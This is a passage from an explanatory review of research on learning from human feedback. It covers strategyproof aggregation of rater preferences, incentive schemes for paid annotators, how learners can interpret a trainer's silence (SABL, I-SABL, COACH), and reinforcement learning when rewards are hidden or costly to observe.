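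To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Disagreements among raters can then be settled one feature at a time, like the choice among 2, 4 and 9. Their algorithm estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's own comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable set of medians that the margins of error allow.

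This is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation error can make a mild liking look like a dislike, which gives raters a small reason to overstate. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain from lying scales with √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Each rater's comparisons also have to cover all the policies that a lie could produce, whereas ordinary RLHF guarantees require good data only about the best policy.

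For k raters who each make n comparisons, the bound on lost policy quality has one part proportional to √(d/k), which shrinks as k increases, and another proportional to k√(d/n), which grows. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The first part of the bound also looks too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more raters join, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 30% of raters want a feature with strength 1 and 70% dislike it with strength 0.1. The average is +0.23, so the group would be better off with the feature. But the median is −0.1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm leaves the feature out.

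The assumption that features are independent is also strong. Adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer, and even the concision-and-warmth example breaks the assumption, because switching between its two answers changes both features at once. The results are theoretical, and the paper doesn't test the method on real raters.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) get exact strategyproofness with a different simplification. They treat the deployed model as facing many separate either-or questions and assume that each person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each question. The developer can then hold a vote on each one. Votes record only which side each person is on, so nobody can exaggerate how strongly they feel, but a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a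 strong one.

They also find that ordinary pooled RLHF can act like the draw among colleagues if raters always pick the answer they prefer and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question. Honest labels are then already the strongest signal a rater can send. This result assumes that the model reproduces the raters' split. If training makes the model almost always give an answer that only 60% of raters prefer, as a small β can, raters again have a reason to misreport.

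*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims only to limit the incentive to misreport. It measures a group's satisfaction by how often the model gives that group's favourite answer, and shows that each group does best by naming its true favourite. Groups may still gain by misreporting the rest of their ranking, but that gain is bounded.

### Raters who save effort

Raters who care only about pay create a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here the AI company) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality it can't observe directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent effort as η, the share of items that the rater reads carefully. The rater flips a coin on the rest. Careful reading takes effort, so such a rater does best with η at 0 if pay is flat. To change that, the company has to check some of the work and make pay depend on the result.

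Checking raters against an expert's labels works badly for preferences, because a careful rater may disagree with the expert. Using four preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checks it would take to tell a careful rater from a careless one if the checker knew exactly how likely people were to prefer each answer. Even with that knowledge, three of the datasets required about 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is so much checking that the company might as well have the experts do the labelling.

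Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and see whether they choose the same answer. The chance of a match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how often careful raters contradict themselves. With δ at 0.02, a rater who reads everything matches 99% of the time, one who reads half the items about 75%, and one who reads nothing 50%. In the calculations, this check usually beats the expert, especially on datasets with many close calls.

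The scheme depends on careful raters being very consistent, though, which is least likely when the two answers are close in quality. If a careful rater picks A only 75% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula allows, their two choices will match just 62.5% of the time. A rater can also pass without reading the answers, by always picking the longer one. The model excludes this strategy by assuming that careless raters choose at random.

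The company can then use the checks to set pay, either by offering a bonus for passing a threshold or by paying in proportion to the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure the company's loss under each scheme relative to an ideal in which it can see effort directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and like 1/n under proportional pay, and it can't shrink faster than 1/n under any scheme. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by three-quarters under proportional pay, but by only a little over half under a bonus.

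The bonus does worse because raters respond to the threshold. As the test gets more accurate, raters can lower their effort to just above the passing level and still expect to pass. They could still fail by bad luck, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. The result therefore assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay. If they cared only about average pay, the company could reach the ideal with a single check.

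### Golden questions

A company can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows, called *golden questions*. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the principal–agent theory to this case. They conclude that the answers should be close to certain, so that a wrong answer suggests carelessness rather than an unusual opinion, and that the questions should look like all the others, or raters will try hard only on those. To find such questions, they pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choices matched the recorded labels for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

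They tried this with 90 workers on Prolific, a study-recruitment site. Each worker was asked to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were checks, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 workers, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

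Workers who passed the golden questions got 92.2% of the remaining seven comparisons right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. So golden questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, but the gap was wider by only about 0.3 of a question per worker.

The instructed checks were also at a disadvantage. The task was to choose the *safer* answer, but one check told workers to select an answer explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media. A worker who judged the answers carefully but missed or distrusted the added instruction would have failed.

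The trial doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder, because every worker was offered it. Two questions are also a weak test, since a worker who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in a thousand for all ten of ten questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, partly because workers can game a small set.

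Golden questions do little to stop a rater who wants to steer the model. Such a rater can answer the obvious questions honestly, collect the bonus, and misreport only on contested questions, which can't safely be used as golden questions.

### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

If a company has no known answers to check raters against, it could pay them for agreeing with one another. But this encourages people with minority views to hide them. Suppose 20% of raters prefer answer B and the rest prefer A, and a rater who prefers B thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater does too. If the company pays for matches, this rater would expect to earn more by saying A, which has a 60% chance of matching.

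*Peer prediction* fixes this by treating each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early version, by Miller and colleagues (2005), among contracts that compare different raters' labels. In that version, the company converts each report into a probability that the next rater will say B, which in this example is 40% for a report of B and 15% for a report of A. The company then pays according to the forecast's accuracy, for instance 1 minus the squared error. A rater who prefers B expects 0.76 for saying so and 0.70 for saying A. A rater who prefers A also does better by being honest.

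The scheme works only if the other raters are honest. If everyone says A without reading, each earns 0.98, whereas honest raters earn 0.85 on average. The company also has to know the 40% and 15% figures in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the need for these figures by asking raters to predict how others will answer and rewarding answers that turn out more common than predicted. It requires more work from each rater and many raters on the same question.

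These payment rules don't apply to people who rate for free. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies feedback from ordinary chatbot users and uses differences in quality between models to decide how much weight to give each user's choices.

### How real is the threat?

There is very little direct evidence that paid raters act strategically. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a data-labelling platform, and wrote that "people tried to cheat and scam the system", but this is one person's account of other people's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what strategic raters could do, but present no cases of raters doing so.

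Unreliable feedback is much better documented than deliberate misreporting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so it didn't average out. They attribute it to people often answering without a settled opinion, which can happen even when raters are trying and don't intend to mislead. Still, the result shows that a subset of raters can change what a model learns from a dataset.

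A single rater usually has much less influence. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, so each would supply 2.5% of the labels if the work were split equally. Suppose raters pick A over B 70% of the time, and one of the 40 switches to always picking B. The share for A falls to about 68%, and the learned reward gap between A and B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.77, so the model still favours A. If the raters had been split 51 to 49 in favour of A, the same switch would have put B ahead. Ten raters acting together could reduce A's share from 70% to 52.5%.

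Most contractors also have little reason to try to steer a model, because their pay doesn't depend on how it turns out. They would also need to know roughly what other raters were reporting and how the developer combines the reports. An organised group of users with a cause has a stronger motive. A lone rater is most likely to succeed in subjects or languages that few others cover, where one person may supply most of the labels.

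## What should a learner infer when a trainer says nothing?

Golden questions and peer prediction both rely on the rater submitting an answer. A *trainer*, a person who gives live feedback to an agent while it acts, can also watch an action and not respond. This is *silence*: the trainer was watching and could have responded, but didn't. (A hidden reward is different, because it counts towards the agent's objective even though the agent can't see it.)

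The meaning of silence depends on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog gets something right and do nothing when it gets something wrong, so a missing treat suggests a mistake. Other owners scold the dog when it jumps on the sofa and do nothing when it stays off, so their silence suggests that the dog is behaving well. A program that misjudges which kind of trainer it has can learn the opposite of what the trainer wants.

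### How people train

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Trainers could press a key to reward or punish the dog, or do nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would. The volunteers were mainly university students and amateur dog trainers. In the first study, 71 of 126 users finished training at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did.

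A longer paper, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), adds experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
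|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The two groups differ so much partly because the researchers recruited volunteers from dog-training forums. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers probably represent the general public better, but they earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything.

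The agent's appearance made no significant difference. When the dog cried out when punished, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10–14% without the cry. Loftin and colleagues found that this difference was not significant either, yet they conclude that such factors did influence trainers.

### How much one silence is worth

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The first, μ+, is the chance that the trainer withholds praise from an action they judge correct. The second, μ−, is the chance that they withhold criticism from an action they judge wrong. The third, ε, is the chance that they misjudge the action in the first place. Silence can then come about in two ways, with or without a misjudgement:

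P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

A reward-focused trainer might have μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. After a correct action, the chance of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.14. After a wrong action, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86. If the learner initially gave the action a 50% chance of being correct, it should lower that to 14% after silence.

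With a punishment-focused trainer, whose μ+ is 0.9 and μ− is 0.1, the chance that the action was right rises to 86% after the same silence. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the learner should ignore it.

Praise is stronger evidence than silence. The reward-focused trainer praises a correct action 85.5% of the time and a wrong one 4.5% of the time, so praise raises the probability that an action was correct from 50% to 95%. But this trainer is silent half the time, so a learner that ignores silence loses a lot of information. By the measure of information used earlier for comparisons, each action yields about 0.36 bits from explicit feedback alone and about 0.56 bits if the learner also uses silence.

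Silence can be informative even from a trainer whom the table counts as balanced. Suppose a trainer punishes nearly every mistake (μ− of 0.05) but lets 40% of correct actions pass without comment. They count as balanced because they respond to more than half of both correct and incorrect actions. With ε still at 0.05, their silence raises the probability that an action was correct from 50% to 85%.

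The learning algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), applies this reasoning to every action:

1. For each of the 12 places where a rat can appear, it starts by giving all four directions a 25% chance of being the correct one.
2. When a rat appears, the dog runs in the direction with the highest chance.
3. The algorithm takes the trainer's response, or silence, and works out how likely it would have been if each direction were the correct one. It multiplies each direction's chance by that likelihood.
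4. It rescales the four chances to add up to 100%.

If the dog runs left and the reward-focused trainer is silent, the probability that left is correct falls from 25% to 5%, and the probability for each of the other directions rises to about 32%. The dog will therefore try another direction next time. If the trainer had praised the dog, the probability for left would have risen to 86%.

Trainers make the kind of mistakes that ε represents. Loftin and colleagues estimated an error rate of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study, and one participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first. The estimates use only explicit feedback, because nobody can tell whether a silent trainer misjudged the action.

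### Working out the trainer's strategy

SABL needs μ+ and μ− in advance, but a developer is unlikely to know them. Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, estimates them during training. Suppose explicit rewards and punishments have already shown which way the dog should run from three of the 12 starting points. The algorithm can then count how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong moves from those three. If most of the silences followed wrong moves, the trainer is probably reward-focused, and silence at the other nine points suggests a mistake too.

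In practice I-SABL does both jobs together, using a standard statistical method called expectation maximisation. It starts with a random guess at the correct directions. Given that guess, it calculates how plausible every combination of μ+ and μ− is, with no initial preference for any of them. It then picks a new direction for each starting point by finding the one with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

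where the counts cover only the times when the dog ran in that direction from that point. It repeats these steps until the directions stop changing.

The weight α is positive whenever trainers are right more often than wrong. β is negative when the inferred strategy is reward-focused, positive when it is punishment-focused and close to zero when it is balanced. If the algorithm assigned probability 1 to the reward-focused trainer from the example, each silence would count against a direction about 60% as much as a punishment.

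I-SABL can infer whether a trainer's silence is positive or negative feedback only if the trainer also gives some explicit feedback.

### How much the algorithms gained

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two numerical programs, which count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average in each situation. One skips steps where the trainer is silent, and the other counts silence as zero. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of SABL sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the numerical programs.

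That gain didn't come from interpreting silence. The researchers had set SABL to assume a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence, as one of the numerical programs did. The gain may have come from how SABL handles mistaken responses. It uses only the trainer's last response to each action, so someone who presses the wrong key can correct it immediately, whereas the numerical programs add up all the responses, including the mistaken one.

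The second volunteer study is better evidence about silence, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignores silence. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions. Most of these trainers had experience with dogs, and they began about three-quarters of the sessions with a reward-focused strategy, so I-SABL had a lot of informative silence to learn from. The two algorithms were about equally fast until the dog had learned three-quarters of the task, which is expected if I-SABL first needs explicit feedback to identify the trainer's strategy. Neither study compared I-SABL directly with the numerical programs.

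Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent had to learn where to go on a 15-by-15 grid and which obstacles to avoid. There were 192 possible combinations of goal and obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right combination. "Failed" means the agent didn't learn the right behaviour in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting balanced | SABL expecting reward-focused | SABL expecting punishment-focused |
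|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time with the reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers, but interpreting it backwards was much worse. An agent that wrongly expects a punishment-focused trainer treats silence after a mistake as approval and becomes more confident in the mistake. With the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the trainer had fewer mistakes to punish as the agent improved.

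These simulated trainers behaved exactly as the algorithms' model assumes, with the same three values for each strategy throughout. Real trainers are less consistent, so the simulations probably overstate the gains.

### Telling trainers what silence will mean

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by telling trainers how the agent will interpret silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015; described in a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people teach an agent to play Pac-Man. They told the trainers that the agent would take silence as either positive or negative, and the trainers used silence differently depending on the instruction. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence as the trainers had been told it would.

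The learning method came from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), who treat each piece of feedback as a direct label of an action as right or wrong. When the trainer was silent, their original version inferred nothing about what the trainer wanted. Cederborg and colleagues show that the same method can use silence if the trainers and the agent share a convention about what it means.

The human trainers also taught the agent better than an automatic critic based on one way to win. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the trainers may not have discouraged the agent from trying other ways.

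### Praise that fades

A trainer's silence can also change meaning during training. One participant in the dog studies rewarded every correct response and ignored wrong ones at first, then rewarded only some correct responses as the dog improved. Silence therefore became weaker evidence of a mistake. In 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of 144 sessions. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began to punish occasional mistakes once the dog was mostly right.

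Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but tiredness could explain that. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning that people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent has behaved so far.

Mechanical Turk workers watched a virtual dog walk to a goal, which it was supposed to reach quickly without stepping on green squares. They rated each step on a slider from −50 to +50. On the first two walks, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and others saw a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

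The first step of the third walk was therefore the same for everyone, but its average rating was +9.8 from workers with the bad dog, −18.3 from those with the alright dog and −10.8 from those with the good dog. Workers praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because all the workers had rated the same number of walks.

Workers seem to have compared the dog with what they wanted as well as with what it usually did. The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so a comparison with past behaviour alone would give a rating near zero. Workers instead criticised it at least as much as the good dog, which had got worse, though the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant.

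### How a learner can unlearn a good action

Fading praise misleads a learner that treats feedback as a fixed measure of how good an action is. Suppose an agent that sometimes tries new actions received one reward of 1 for taking a detour, which was an improvement at the time. It then found the direct route and received the same reward three times before the trainer stopped responding. If the agent counts silence as zero, a single silent run lowers the direct route's average from 1 to 0.75. The detour's average is still 1, so the agent goes back to the detour until the trainer steps in again.

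SABL can make a similar mistake if it assumes a reward-focused trainer. With the values from the earlier example, nine silences outweigh five rewards. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the trainer as silences accumulate, but it too assumes the trainer uses one strategy for the whole session.

Ignoring silence doesn't fully solve the problem, because praise can also become weaker before it stops. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot running TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict how much feedback each action will receive and chooses the action with the highest prediction. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together. Then they taught it to move towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects,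 it stayed still, so they gave it one more reward. That single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying and the robot moved forward.

The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving forward. The trainer meant the reward as approval for staying still, but it caused the robot to start moving.

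### Reading feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action:

advantage of an action = value of taking that action − average value of what the agent currently does

Suppose the right action in some situation is worth 10, counting its later consequences, and the only alternative is worth 0. If the agent takes the right action 20% of the time, its average is 2, so the right action has an advantage of 8 over that average. The advantage falls to 1 when the agent takes the right action 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always does. A trainer whose praise follows the advantage will gradually stop praising the action, even though it is still worth 10.

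Advantage also explains why a trainer might reward an action and later punish it. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 6 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 6 if the agent always takes the worst one, but −4 if it always takes the best.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses this interpretation. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that control its choices, by

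learning rate × feedback × gradient of log π(action)

where π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A weak reward still strengthens the action, only by a smaller amount, so the robot in the ball-and-cylinder test would become more inclined to stay still.

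If feedback matches the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve. But a trainer can't see the policy's probabilities and has to estimate them by watching the learner act. The results with the alright dog also suggest that people don't follow the advantage exactly.

COACH learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the other two, which the trainer built up from parts, such as going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and used training methods that COACH was designed to support, so this is mainly evidence that COACH can work on a real robot.

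COACH avoids unlearning by treating silence as no information, so it can't learn from a reward-focused trainer's silence after a mistake. SABL can, but it assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with synthetic feedback, the success of such algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback matched their assumptions.

### The kinds of feedback a person didn't choose

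Trainers often have options besides praise, criticism and silence, such as pushing a robot's arm, giving it an instruction or switching it off. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat all of these as choices from a set of options, each of which leads to some behaviour by the robot. They assume the person is more likely to choose an option if it leads to better behaviour.

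An off switch is the simplest case. The robot carries on with its plan unless the person presses the switch, in which case it stays where it is. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a press, with stopping and carrying on as the two options compared, in place of two answers. Not pressing the switch is therefore evidence that carrying on is better than stopping, provided that the person is watching and can reach the switch.

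Jeon and colleagues argue that a person's choice among the available kinds of feedback, which they call the *meta-choice*, is itself evidence. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal along a path that crosses three squares of lava, and the best available correction would still cross one. If the person switches the robot off, they show that reaching the goal isn't worth crossing three squares. Because they could have corrected the path instead, they also show that it isn't worth crossing even one. A robot that considers only the off switch misses this second conclusion.

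Jeon and colleagues model the decision in two stages. The person first chooses a kind of feedback, and is more likely to choose one with a higher expected reward. They then choose a particular response of that kind. When the parameter β₀ is 0, they choose the kind of feedback at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the kind with the highest expected reward.

Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated people in a grid with lava. A robot that used the meta-choice learned more about the reward and performed better in new grids, and its lead grew as β₀ rose. But when the simulated people chose the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they had chosen it carefully did much worse. The researchers advise dropping the assumption if people seem to choose poorly. Real people might also switch a robot off because the button is closer than its arm, and the researchers point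 out that a fuller model would include effort.

### What carries over to language models

Silence is evidence about an output only if someone saw the output, could have responded, and had a chance of responding that depended on how good it was. Preference datasets for language models usually fail the first condition, because developers choose which answers to send to raters and nobody looks at most of the rest. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters also didn't see most of what the agent did.

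In SABL's terms, an output that nobody saw is certain to get no rating whether it is good or bad, so the learner should infer nothing from the missing rating. The same is true when a program chooses which pairs people rate by selecting those on which several reward models disagree. That selection depends on predictions the learner already has, so it gives no new information about what people think of the unselected answers.

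The rater usually has no meta-choice either. If the form asks only for a choice between A and B, the learner can't infer anything from the lack of a written correction. Jeon and colleagues similarly say that when a robot's designer decides which kind of feedback to request, it makes sense to treat each response separately.

Policy-dependent feedback is a more serious concern for grades than for comparisons, because a rater grading a single answer has no alternative on the screen to judge it against. The rater needs some other standard, and on a scale from 1 to 7 may give a 6 to an answer that would get a 4 once the model has improved. Mixing grades from different stages of training could therefore make early answers look better than they were. COACH applies feedback to the current policy as it arrives, but a stored dataset can keep a grade long after the rater's expectations have changed.

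Chatbot users are closer to trainers, because they see an answer and can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But most of their silence probably means that they didn't bother to press either. If users respond to 2% of good answers and 4% of bad ones, silence raises the chance that an answer was good from 50% to only 50.5%. A developer could combine this weak evidence over thousands of similar answers, but would need accurate estimates of both response rates. If users responded to 4% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, silence would instead be weak evidence that an answer was bad.

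## Can a model learn when some rewards are hidden from it?

A trainer's silence can be evidence if the trainer saw the action and could have responded, but often nobody is there to respond. For example, a robot that waters house plants gets no feedback on days when its owner is out, though it still helps or harms the plants. The reward on those days is a *hidden reward*, which counts towards the robot's objective even though the robot never observes it.

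A hidden reward differs from a reward of zero because it could have any value, while a zero means the outcome was neutral. Hidden rewards also differ from rare ones. In a maze where the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, the agent receives a number at every step, and each 0 correctly indicates that it hasn't found the exit yet. If the rewards were hidden, the agent could reach the exit a thousand times without learning that the exit was worth anything.

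*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) shows what happens when a learner treats hidden rewards as zeros. A simulated robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only if it asks for monitoring, which subtracts 0.2 per step. One learner recorded every unseen reward as 0, and it never stopped asking for monitoring. Watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 with monitoring (1 minus the 0.2 penalty) and 0 without it, although the plant benefits equally either way. This explains why the learner asked for monitoring while watering, but not why it also asked while walking around. A second learner discarded every step with an unseen reward, and still asked for monitoring whenever it watered. A third fitted a reward model to the rewards it had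 seen and used the model's predictions to fill in the rest. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and earned the most reward.

### What is one look worth?

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest case, in which the agent can see any reward for a fixed fee c. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the resulting reward. It tries to maximize the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus the fees. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. A doctor's evaluation won't change whether the next patient benefits, so the researchers have to decide whether knowing the result is worth £5,000.

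Suppose an agent has N rounds and two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second either always pays 1 or always pays 0, with even odds. Without looking, the agent can expect 0.5 per round from either option, or 0.5N in total. If it tries the second option in the first round and looks, it still expects 0.5 from that round. After that, it earns 1 per round if the second option pays 1 and goes back to the first option if not, for an average of 0.75. The gain is therefore

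0.5 + 0.75(N − 1) − c − 0.5N = 0.25(N − 1) − c

With a fee of 2, looking breaks even at 9 rounds and gains 22.75 over 100 rounds. Each round of delay reduces the gain by 0.25, so the agent should look immediately or not at all. A second look would be worthless here because the option always gives the same reward.

When rewards vary, one look at an option can be worthless even though two would be useful. Suppose the first option gives a reward of 0.7. The second gives a reward of 1 either 80% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely, and otherwise gives nothing. If the agent looks once and sees a 1, the second option's expected reward rises to 0.68, which is still below 0.7, so the agent wouldn't switch. If it looks again and sees another 1, the expected reward rises to 0.76, so it would switch. An agent that considers only the next look would value it at zero and never take it.

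Krueger and colleagues warn about this error, but avoiding it takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation has to consider every set of results the agent might see. For options that give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities, the number of cases grows like n^(2K) for K options and n rounds, so two options and 1,000 rounds give about a trillion cases. The best plan still has a simple form when the same options are available every round. The agent looks at rewards for a while and then stops looking for good. If a look isn't worth the fee in one round, it won't be worth it in the next, because the agent will know no more and have less time to use what it learns.

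The fee also makes learning slower. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option and never paying to look. Over n rounds, worst-case regret grows like n^(1/2) when rewards are visible and like n^(2/3) when the agent pays to see them. With 64 times as many rounds, it is 8 times as large in the first case and 16 times as large in the second. The growth rates differ because of options that are nearly equal. Testing the slightly worse option loses little reward when looking is free, but the fee for a look stays the same however close the options are.

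Some rewards aren't worth any effort to observe. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning how good that position is can't improve anyone's play.

### Why ordinary exploration fails

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by *optimism*. They give every untried action a high estimated value and choose the action with the highest estimate. If the reward turns out to be lower, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else. Another common method, Thompson sampling, draws one plausible version of the environment at random and acts as if it were the true one.

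Schulze and Evans explain that neither method would ever choose to look at a reward, because both plan as if the rewards were already known, and looking would then bring a penalty and no benefit. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures, including ones in which the agent looks and then uses what it learned. On 25 small random environments, it earned an average of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that looks at the first few results of each action. But in one larger environment, with 10 states and 50 episodes, the simple rule earned 42.9 and BAMCP++ earned 32.9. Looking helps only if the agent then uses the result well, and in most of the simulated futures it didn't. In one test with a 15-round horizon, even after 100,000 simulations, the algorithm wrongly preferred not to look.

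An agent can't always buy a look on the spot, either. It may first have to switch on a sensor or find a supervisor. The *monitored Markov decision process* describes such cases. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and a reward for each action. The monitored version adds a second process, the *monitor*, which has its own states and actions. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, set out what happens at each step:

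1. The agent chooses an action in the environment and an action towards the monitor, such as moving right and leaving a button alone.
2. The environment produces a reward, which counts whether or not the agent sees it.
3. The monitor passes on either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed".
4. The monitor produces a reward of its own, often a cost, which the agent always sees.

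The agent's objective is the sum of both rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. The theory assumes that the monitor never passes on a false number.

In Parisi and colleagues' main example, the agent is in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. It starts near the left end. Each coin counts toward the agent's reward as soon as it is collected, but the agent sees the coin's value only if it has first pressed a button that turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to go straight to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press the button at some point to learn this.

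An optimistic agent never does. It starts with the same high estimate for both coins and goes to the small one on the left because it is closer. The monitor returns ⊥, so the estimate stays high, and the agent collects the small coin in every later episode. Adding visible rewards elsewhere wouldn't help. If every empty cell carried a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the agent would still choose the small coin, because it could reach that coin sooner and end the penalties.

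### Exploring without relying on rewards

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to let the agent explore without using its reward estimates. Their algorithm counts how often the agent has taken each action in each combined state of the environment and the monitor. Collecting the large coin with monitoring on therefore has a separate count from collecting it with monitoring off. At step t, the algorithm finds the least-tried combination and calculates

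log t / number of times tried

If this ratio is above a set threshold, the agent tries that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent would need to have tried every combination at least 7 times by step 1,000 and 14 times by step 1,000,000. The agent never stops exploring, but it spends a shrinking share of its time doing so.

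To reach the chosen combination, the agent uses a second set of estimates of how quickly each action leads there. It learns these from a signal that is 1 when it arrives and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees whether it has arrived, so hidden rewards can't distort these estimates.

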